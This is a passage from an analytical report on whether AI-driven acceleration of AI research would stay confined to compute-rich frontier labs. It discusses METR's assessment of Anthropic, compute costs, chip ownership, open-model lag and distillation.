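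The outcome depends on how quickly P rises. If P keeps up with the growing number of researchers, the usual model holds. If P rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than software quality, an intelligence explosion still happens, but later. If P rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

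A low ceiling on how many automated researchers can usefully work at once would help small actors relative to labs. If the ceiling were 100,000, a lab that can run 20 million would get no more from them than an actor that can run 200,000, and an actor that can run 20,000 would get a fifth as much. Both small actors would still have far fewer chips for experiments, and the lab could move its surplus chips to that use. The lab might also have better coordination tools, such as Anthropic's agent teams (Trammell's example), which let many AI agents work on one project. But these tools are software, so copying them doesn't require more chips.

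If the ceiling rises more slowly than the workforce, even an actor with 1% of the lab's chips will eventually reach it too, as long as its loop keeps running. Having fewer researchers will then no longer hold that actor back, although the lab may be far ahead by that time.

Trammell says researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises. One experiment he suggests is to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much they achieve in a fixed time. This would show at what group size agents start to duplicate each other's work, and give a direct estimate of how much a lab gains from having 100 times as many researchers as somebody else.

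### More tasks or cheaper researchers

Counting researchers by tokens also assumes that enough weak researchers can do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates two ways AI can improve as a researcher. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much research a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks.

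Research tasks in this model are poor substitutes for each other. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks very quickly and then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and do less work on each. The slower of the two improvements therefore determines the overall pace of research.

Two upper limits on research output make this precise. Let L be the number of human researchers, X the number of human researchers that the AI systems are worth, and h the share of tasks that only humans can do. Research output cannot exceed L + X, the whole workforce. It also cannot exceed

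L / h^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, which makes the exponent about 2.6. If humans still have to do 10% of the tasks, unlimited automated labour makes the organisation at most 367 times as productive as its human staff alone.

Before AI can do nearly everything, an actor can therefore lose much less from a shortage of inference compute than the feedback equation implies. Suppose a lab has 10,000 automated researchers for every human one, and an outsider has the same human staff but 1% of the inference compute. Tadepalli's formula gives these outputs, as multiples of what the humans could do alone:

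| Tasks AI can do | Lab | Outsider | Lab's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 315 | 68 | 4.6-fold |
| 99% | 7,800 | 101 | 77-fold |

At 90%, human labour limits both the lab and the outsider, and most of the lab's extra automated researchers sit idle waiting for people to do their part. At 99%, the lab has enough work to keep its automated researchers busy, while the outsider has too few automated researchers for the work available. If the outsider also had only 1% of the lab's human staff, it would be 100 times less productive than the lab in both rows, so at this stage a shortage of skilled people can matter more than a shortage of chips.

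In this model, progress accelerates in the long run if two returns are both above 1. Each return is like r, but is the number of times one margin doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year by Tadepalli's pooled estimate, while research effort at the labs has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency return is therefore only 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

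The capability return is much higher, at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the software tasks that a model completes half of the time. If research tasks have the same mix of lengths as the long tasks in METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. This estimate extrapolates a long way, from software tasks with clear goals to all of AI research.

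Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. This is a disadvantage for actors short of inference compute, because the proofs in the paper's appendix show that the slower margin also determines which resource matters in the long run. When capability is slower, the pace depends on the number of human researchers, not on compute. When efficiency is slower, the pace depends on the stock of inference compute, and an actor with 1% of the lab's stock can be up to 100 times slower. The 630-fold slowdown can't occur here because the model doesn't allow λ above 1. As in the simpler models, the amount of compute doesn't affect whether progress accelerates.

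That result assumes that small actors get the same efficiency gains from their research as labs do, which they might not. The estimates that Tadepalli pools range from 1.17 log points a year for the cost of running models down to 0.09 for training improvements whose benefit doesn't depend on scale. If the 0.09 applied to an actor confined to small models, its efficiency return would be about 0.1, and its progress would fade quickly. The pooled figure is uncertain for everyone, and Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

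### What heavy use costs

The labs' use of AI gives a rough idea of the price of an automated workforce. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using over $600 worth of coding agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and the member at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000 worth. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that the heaviest tenth of users were using around $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer.

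An outsider paying list prices for 250 working days a year would spend $150,000 to match the median researcher and $1.75 million to match one at the 90th percentile. Twenty researchers at the higher level would cost $35 million a year. A well-funded start-up or a government institute could afford that, but most university groups couldn't. OpenAI pays only the cost of running its own chips, not list prices.

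This is still far from running 200,000 automated researchers. The cost of running that many depends on the cost of a day of automated research. Chan and colleagues' 500,000 tokens would cost $5 at $10 per million, the price Epoch uses for GPT-5's output. Epoch estimates $1 to $10 for work that takes a person an hour, or $8 to $80 for an eight-hour day.

OpenAI's figures suggest a higher cost. If a tenth of its researchers use more than $7,000 a day and the next 40% use more than $600, the average must be above $940. OpenAI also reports 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, so one agent-day costs at least $300:

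| Basis for the cost | Per day of automated research | 20,000 researchers for a year | 200,000 researchers for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' token count | $5 | $37 million | $365 million |
| Epoch's cost per hour | $8 to $80 | $58 million to $580 million | $580 million to $5.8 billion |
| OpenAI's spending | $300 or more | $2.2 billion or more | $22 billion or more |

The last row gives reason to doubt the estimate of 20 million. At $10 per million tokens, $300 buys 30 million tokens, which is 60 times what Chan and colleagues allow for a day of work. If a day of work took that many tokens, OpenAI could run only about 330,000 researchers, and an actor with 1% of its inference compute could run about 3,300.

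The comparison is loose, because newer models may cost more per token and the bill covers the text agents read as well as the text they write. An agent may also do more or less in eight hours than a person does. But the comparison suggests that the agents heavy users run today cost far more than the automated researchers in the workforce estimate, and that a small actor might get a workforce the size of a lab's present staff rather than one many times larger.

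Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continues, work that cost $7,000 a day in August 2026 will cost about $540 a day by August 2027. An outsider who wants to repeat what OpenAI's researchers did that summer can therefore wait until it is affordable. Keeping up with them is harder, because the heaviest users' spending rose about sevenfold over the same summer.

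## What measurements from inside the labs show

A lab's spending on coding agents shows how much AI help its researchers use, but not how much faster its models improve as a result. Only the lab has the data to measure that, and for most of 2026 outsiders had to rely on the labs' own accounts. That changed somewhat on 5 November, when METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizons, published a study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

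### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's internal data, which METR staff studied from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. The team didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and worked only from records and interviews.

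The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results on many benchmarks into one capability score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Some of the models behind that figure were unknown to the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Brinsa adds that, with these models included, the faster pace seems more likely to be a sustained shift than a single leap.

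The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Anthropic's slow progress before late 2025 may also make the later rise look bigger than it was.

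Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The 1.4 figure does not measure acceleration at other labs, since the pooled data still include Anthropic.

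Using the index and other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where a grader can check the answer. Research taste, which drives the fastest explosions in the AI Futures Model, is hard to test that way.

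### Why progress sped up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic may still have been adding training compute at its usual rate, so METR's result isn't evidence of an explosion driven by software alone.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this number substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

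AI mostly worked as an assistant. METR concluded that it could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". One said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI help they now tried far more.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects on their own work. In October, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They answered by voting with emoji on Slack, and METR treated the results as very weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative response.

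METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its conclusion.

This finding is limited evidence about premise 1 of the lab argument, because a company that can buy more chips, or move them from other uses, may never notice that its research depends on them. An actor with a fixed supply could run short on the first day.

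### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the assessment that was not already public. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) quotes METR as saying that it submitted about 100 pages and that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR could say that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it accepts that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

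Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were also commercially sensitive. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. If he is right that the details could help other developers, at least some of the acceleration comes from knowledge that rivals could use.

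Two other facts about the process affect how much to trust the result. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious than its private estimates. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research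 group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much faster the researchers must be

To double the pace at which models improve, AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

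Cotra first notes that progress comes from both software and training compute. If software normally supplies a share s of progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve (1+s)/s times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. That is 3 times as fast if software normally supplies half of progress, and 2.5 times if it supplies two thirds. She gives the same range, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

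Cotra's second step accounts for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in software, so going 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more AI help. Cotra thinks that after several months at that pace, the researchers may need to be about 10 times as productive as they would be without AI. She notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report, though the match could easily be a coincidence given how METR collected those answers.

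METR (2026) had guessed in a July note that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive to double overall research and development. This is lower than Cotra's figure, which may partly be because Cotra also allows for training compute and for ideas getting harder to find.

By her figures, software at Anthropic was improving 2 to 3 times as fast in October 2026 as it had before. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the fictional lab OpenBrain reaches a progress multiplier of 3 in January 2027. If AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic, the company was roughly on the scenario's schedule.

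### Tadepalli's reply

Cotra's second step assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before. In a 28 November post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that it almost certainly grew faster, because AI help gives a lab a strong reason to buy or reassign more chips for experiments. This reduces the share of the acceleration due to AI itself from METR's 80% to less than half.

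He uses a formula that he credits to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. With L for research labour and K for experiment compute,

software progress ∝ L^0.55 · K^0.45

This is the production function with an elasticity of exactly 1. Suppose AI makes every researcher u times as productive, so effective labour grows from L to uL. There are then more ideas to test, which makes an extra chip u^0.55 times as valuable. If chip prices haven't changed, the lab should keep adding chips until the value of an extra one falls back to its old level. That value is inversely proportional to K^0.55, where K is experiment compute, so the lab stops when K has also grown u-fold.

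Progress is then u^0.55 · u^0.45 = u times as fast. In proportional terms, better-equipped researchers contribute 55% of that gain and the extra compute 45%. If METR's 80% covers both, AI's direct share of the whole acceleration is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%. Experiment compute accounts for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%.

METR's findings are compatible with Tadepalli's account. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which leaves experiment compute as a possible cause. A company that was rapidly adding chips for experiments would not have reported a shortage of them. The account would also predict that the researcher now tests far more ideas. Anthropic probably had the money for the chips too. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI.

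None of this measures how much experiment compute Anthropic actually added. Tadepalli infers the increase from what a sensible company would do, and the assumption of a constant price is doubtful. A lab that needs more chips quickly may have to take them from paying customers or from a training run, and each further chip it takes costs it more. It would then stop well short of u-fold growth. For researchers who are four times as productive, the formula gives these shares of the total acceleration:

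| Growth in experiment compute caused by AI help | AI's direct share | Experiment compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 0% |
| 2-fold | 57% | 23% |
| 4-fold (Tadepalli's case) | 44% | 36% |

AI's direct share stays above half as long as experiment compute grew less than about 2.8-fold because of AI.

Tadepalli says that his headline result doesn't depend on this particular formula. This is true of the growth in compute. Whenever doubling both inputs doubles the output, the value of an extra chip depends only on the ratio of chips to effective labour, so at a constant price the lab restores the old ratio whatever the elasticity. But the division of credit does depend on the formula. If the 0.45 were two thirds, which is compute's share of research spending in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, AI's direct contribution would fall to about 27%.

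The disagreement is partly about how to count the effect of the extra chips. METR could reasonably credit it to AI, because Anthropic would have had no reason to add the chips without AI help. But the choice matters for a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy called "dramatically accelerated progress". By Cotra's reading, the company passes it when capabilities advance at least twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much, and when the speed-up is plausibly due to automated research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. The second condition is harder to satisfy if much of the speed-up came from experiment compute. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold, and Anthropic wrote in the filing for its sale of shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" it.

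In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt takes a productivity gain of 4 to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and giving them up for staff who do four hours' work in every hour. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful at the time. In the formula, a gain of 4 with unchanged experiment compute makes software progress 2.1 times as fast. If compute grows alongside productivity, a gain of only 2.1 produces the same speed, so Tadepalli's explanation requires much less of the AI.

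### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A lab can move twice as fast as before without reaching *self-sustaining acceleration*. Cunningham and colleagues define this as progress in AI capabilities that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the training compute and every other outside input stay fixed.

Their test adds up two effects of better software on the pace of further improvement. The direct effect is that each advance may make the next one harder or easier to find. The indirect effect runs through AI: better software makes models more capable, and more capable models improve software faster. Each effect is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the pace for a 1% improvement in software. Progress keeps accelerating if

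direct effect + (effect of software on capability × effect of capability on the pace) > 1

In the feedback equation, the direct effect is 1−β and the indirect effect is λ, so the condition becomes λ > β, which is the same as r > 1. Cunningham and colleagues' version is more general because any of the elasticities can change over time. For example, if experiments become a bottleneck, capability has a weaker effect on the pace, which can stop an acceleration that has already begun.

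They then express the threshold in points on Epoch AI's capability index, where each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From speed-ups that engineers have reported, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At 9%, it takes about 27 points to make research ten times as productive, compared with about 16 at 15%. They call the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that the gain per point has been rising lately, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

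The technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He cites Cunningham and colleagues' model in his chart of the loop's strength, but their own numbers imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times as strong. The gap presumably comes from the data put into the model, and it is a reason to be careful with either figure. Naam says he could be wrong and that better data is needed.

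Cunningham and colleagues published on 15 September and Naam on 27 September, both too early to use METR's findings. METR's data from unreleased models count against one of Naam's arguments, that there were no signs of acceleration. They are weaker evidence against his main claim, because Anthropic was still hiring during the year METR studied and was probably adding chips for experiments, while the threshold assumes that neither staff nor chips increase. A lab whose loop is too weak to sustain itself could double its pace for a time by adding enough of both.

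Extrapolating from the doubling is risky for the same reason. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, AI help would have to grow fast enough to outpace diminishing returns without an ever faster supply of chips. Anthropic redacted the most direct evidence on whether it could.

### The labs' own figures

Anthropic also tracks automation by counting tasks. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

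Thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's projection, which extends this steep rise, that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to automate as the work Claude already leads. But labs usually hand over the easier tasks first, and in models such as Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a small share of human work can hold back everything else. An index of who leads the work also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done.

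OpenAI has set a date of March 2028 for an AI researcher able to advance deep learning and alignment. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that in November 2026, around the time OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, it published figures on how its models' perplexity after pretraining had improved over the years. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, so lower is better. OpenAI called on other companies to publish their figures and proposed using the measure to monitor the pace of progress.

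If several labs reported perplexity on the same text, outsiders could compare them with less concern about which models had been tuned to which benchmarks. But perplexity falls when training compute grows as well as when software improves, and it misses the improvements developers make after pretraining. To isolate the software loop, a lab would also have to publish its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues also want labs to disclose what share of technical advances AI produces. They ask for a breakdown of research spending too, which would show whether Tadepalli is right about Anthropic.

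### What an outsider would gain from the same AI

All of these figures come from companies with enormous amounts of compute. They support the "first there" claim, since Anthropic was getting a large speed-up from models that nobody outside the company could use. Testing the "only there" claim would require a comparable measurement of a small actor, and nobody has made one.

The dispute between METR and Tadepalli nevertheless matters for outsiders, who might obtain the same AI but not the extra chips. Suppose software at a lab improves 2.5 times as fast as before, thanks only to AI help and any experiment compute added because of it. Greenblatt's formula then gives the speed-up for an outsider who gets equally good AI help but keeps its old supply of chips:

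| What the lab did | Productivity gain from AI | Lab's speed-up | Outsider's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added no experiment compute | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Added compute in step with productivity | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Each speed-up is relative to the actor's own earlier pace, so a small outsider would still be far slower than the lab. But if METR is right that AI help caused nearly all of the speed-up, the outsider's research accelerates as much as the lab's. On Tadepalli's account, the outsider's research accelerates less and falls further behind for as long as the lab keeps adding chips.

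The comparison also assumes that the actors have equally good AI. Taken at face value, the Slack polls suggest that having Mythos 5 instead of the newest internal model halves the productivity gain, from 12 to 6. In the formula, that makes research about a third slower, however many chips the actor has.

A direct test would follow small teams with a fixed number of chips and measure how fast their software improves before and after they get access to a stronger model. TasteVal comes closest, but it doesn't track whether the researchers' improvements feed back into better AI. METR could measure Anthropic because the company already had years of internal benchmark scores and compute records. A small team would have to start recording its progress well before any acceleration began.

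## Whether others could follow with rented chips, open models and copied ideas

The claim that a software intelligence explosion would happen only inside compute-rich frontier labs assumes that a small outside team couldn't rent the chips, download the model or copy many of the ideas it would need. In 2026 outsiders could do much of all three, usually some months after the labs.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

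Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The last column below shows each median estimate as a share of all the AI chips then running worldwide, roughly 16 million H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world total |
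|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 4% |

Together the five labs used about 38% of the total. The 16 million figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which assumes that chips start running three months after they are sold. If they take six months, only 12 million were running, and the five labs used about half. The computing power they didn't use probably went to smaller language-model companies, open-weight models, the systems that choose advertisements and videos, and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

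Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies. Anthropic also agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent the whole of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Two of the leading labs therefore became leaders using rented chips, and outsiders can use the same market if they have the money and a cloud company accepts them as customers.

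The market for rented chips is getting tighter. By May 2026 the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. In a hypothetical scenario from the same article, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. After five years they would use more than 80% of the total.

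Everyone else's share would fall from 80% to 16% in this example. But the total would be 243 times larger, so everyone else would still have about 48 times as much compute as before. That would bring an explosion within reach of many more outsiders, unless the compute it needs grows along with the labs. (The article doubts that growth on this scale could last without a transformation of the whole economy.)

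### What one per cent of a lab would cost

One per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,400 H100 equivalents. For a rental price, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a chip of roughly this kind. Adding the 30% increase gives these annual rents:

| Share of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | H100 equivalents | Rent for a year |
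|---|---|---|
| 10% | 174,000 | $3 billion to $6 billion |
| 1% | 17,400 | $300 million to $600 million |
| 0.1% | 1,740 | $30 million to $60 million |

An outsider interested only in research could spend less, because OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. But OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If it did so again in 2026, the same 17,400 chips would equal only a quarter of one per cent of its compute by the end of the year.

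Two Chinese companies show what a few per cent of a lab's research budget can achieve. MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) had to disclose their spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared their research and development compute, over roughly a year, with an estimate for OpenAI in 2024:

| Company | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final training |
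|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The last column is mostly spending on experiments, but it also includes work such as generating training data. By this measure, Z.ai spent about 4% as much as OpenAI on exploring ideas, and MiniMax about 2%. OpenAI's research budget has since grown to a projected total of about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

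A company that learns from the leaders which ideas work should be able to skip many of the experiments and spend a larger share of its compute on final training. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai hardly does. Even the MiniMax evidence is shaky, because a family of video models accounts for about 40% of its estimated training cost, and without them final training's share falls to about 12%. Copying may take less compute than discovery, but it has not removed the need for experiments at Z.ai.

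### How far open models lag

An outsider can start from an open-weight model instead of training its own from scratch. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on its capability index by an average of four months, or eight points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI more than eight months. Because the best scores rise in jumps, a four-month lag can coincide with a gap in points that took longer to gain.

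How far open models lag depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly. In October 2025 the general lag was about three months. An entry from August 2025 is relevant to the smallest actors because it found that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI from a year earlier, or sometimes more recent AI.

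Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, think open models are catching up faster. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), they divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They find that the time roughly halved from one era to the next. In the second era, which began with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, it was 8.5 months. In the present era of AI agents, the open model Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

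This is compatible with a steady or even growing lag, because the closed labs keep improving their models. By the time Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7. Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models, since developers can train on very similar tasks. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their own work, although the open model Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

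Outsiders with enough chips could automate AI research once a developer releases an open model that can replace human AI researchers. They would have the model permanently, because nobody can recall it once it is published. If labs reach that level first and stop sharing, outsiders have to wait until an open developer reaches it too.

### Models that stay inside

The lag is the time between releases, but labs use their models before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable. If a lab waits about as long as Anthropic did with Mythos, someone who downloads an open model four months behind the released frontier is about eight months behind the lab's internal models.

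Labs might also decide never to release their best research models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were academics, and the others came from nonprofits and the rest of the industry. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. According to the results section, half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. The figures are hard to reconcile, unless the 17 include people who expected labs to hold back only their strongest versions.

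The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that selling a better AI researcher would help a lab's competitors. In 10 interviews, the reason was that compute is scarce, and chips that serve customers can't do research at the same time. One former lab researcher said that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. Six people mentioned the risk that outsiders would copy a released model. One of them thought labs would never release their largest models and would instead sell cheaper models trained on the larger models' outputs.

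On the other side, ten interviewees cited financial pressure, since labs have to show investors growing revenue. A start-up founder said that secrecy is less likely than people claim because "holding a model back is expensive". Other interviewees expected governments to intervene, and some thought that labs know too little about other industries to use the models well themselves and would earn more by selling access. Three doubted that labs could keep their advantage, since staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and other teams make the same discoveries.

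These interviews are more useful for understanding the arguments than for estimating how many researchers accept them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed were not a random sample. A single author devised the categories, and an AI system sorted the answers for the charts.

The financial argument probably weakens as an explosion begins. A lab earns most from customers when its models are useful to them but not yet much use for improving AI. Once a chip is worth ten times more for research than for serving customers, as the former lab researcher suggested, the lab has good reason to keep both the chip and the model to itself, provided investors will fund the lab in the meantime.

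### How ideas get out

Research ideas spread beyond labs through publication, rumours, job changes and outsiders' guesswork. A small team of academics with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Just knowing that something works can help other teams a great deal, because they then stop spending effort on the alternatives.

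But ideas and people also move towards the labs. Epoch AI stresses that copying narrows a gap only if it helps the side with less compute more. If a lab has ten times as much compute as an outsider and both become twice as efficient, the lab's advantage is still tenfold. Labs read the academic literature and can copy anything in an open model. They also pay better. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

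Outsiders may gain more from distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of a lab's model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Epoch AI estimates that these amount to perhaps 100 billion tokens, and around 4 billion can be enough for distillation. Anson Ho, who wrote the analysis, guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold, but not tenfold across a broad range of abilities.

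Distillation also requires a stronger model that outsiders can use. If labs keep their best systems internal, outsiders can distill only the weaker ones that labs sell.

Secrecy about methods also affects whether others can follow. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by warning against "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", but he didn't say which developers could follow it. If much of the speed-up came from adding chips for experiments, as Tadepalli argues, the redacted details would mainly help other rich labs.

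### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models, has come closest to matching a frontier lab with much less compute. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it worked. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A speculative estimate for o1 is ten times as much, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

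R1 began 12 points behind on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the reasoning era, which are scored so that the era's best model gets 100. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated version in May 2025, but by then OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had moved the frontier again.

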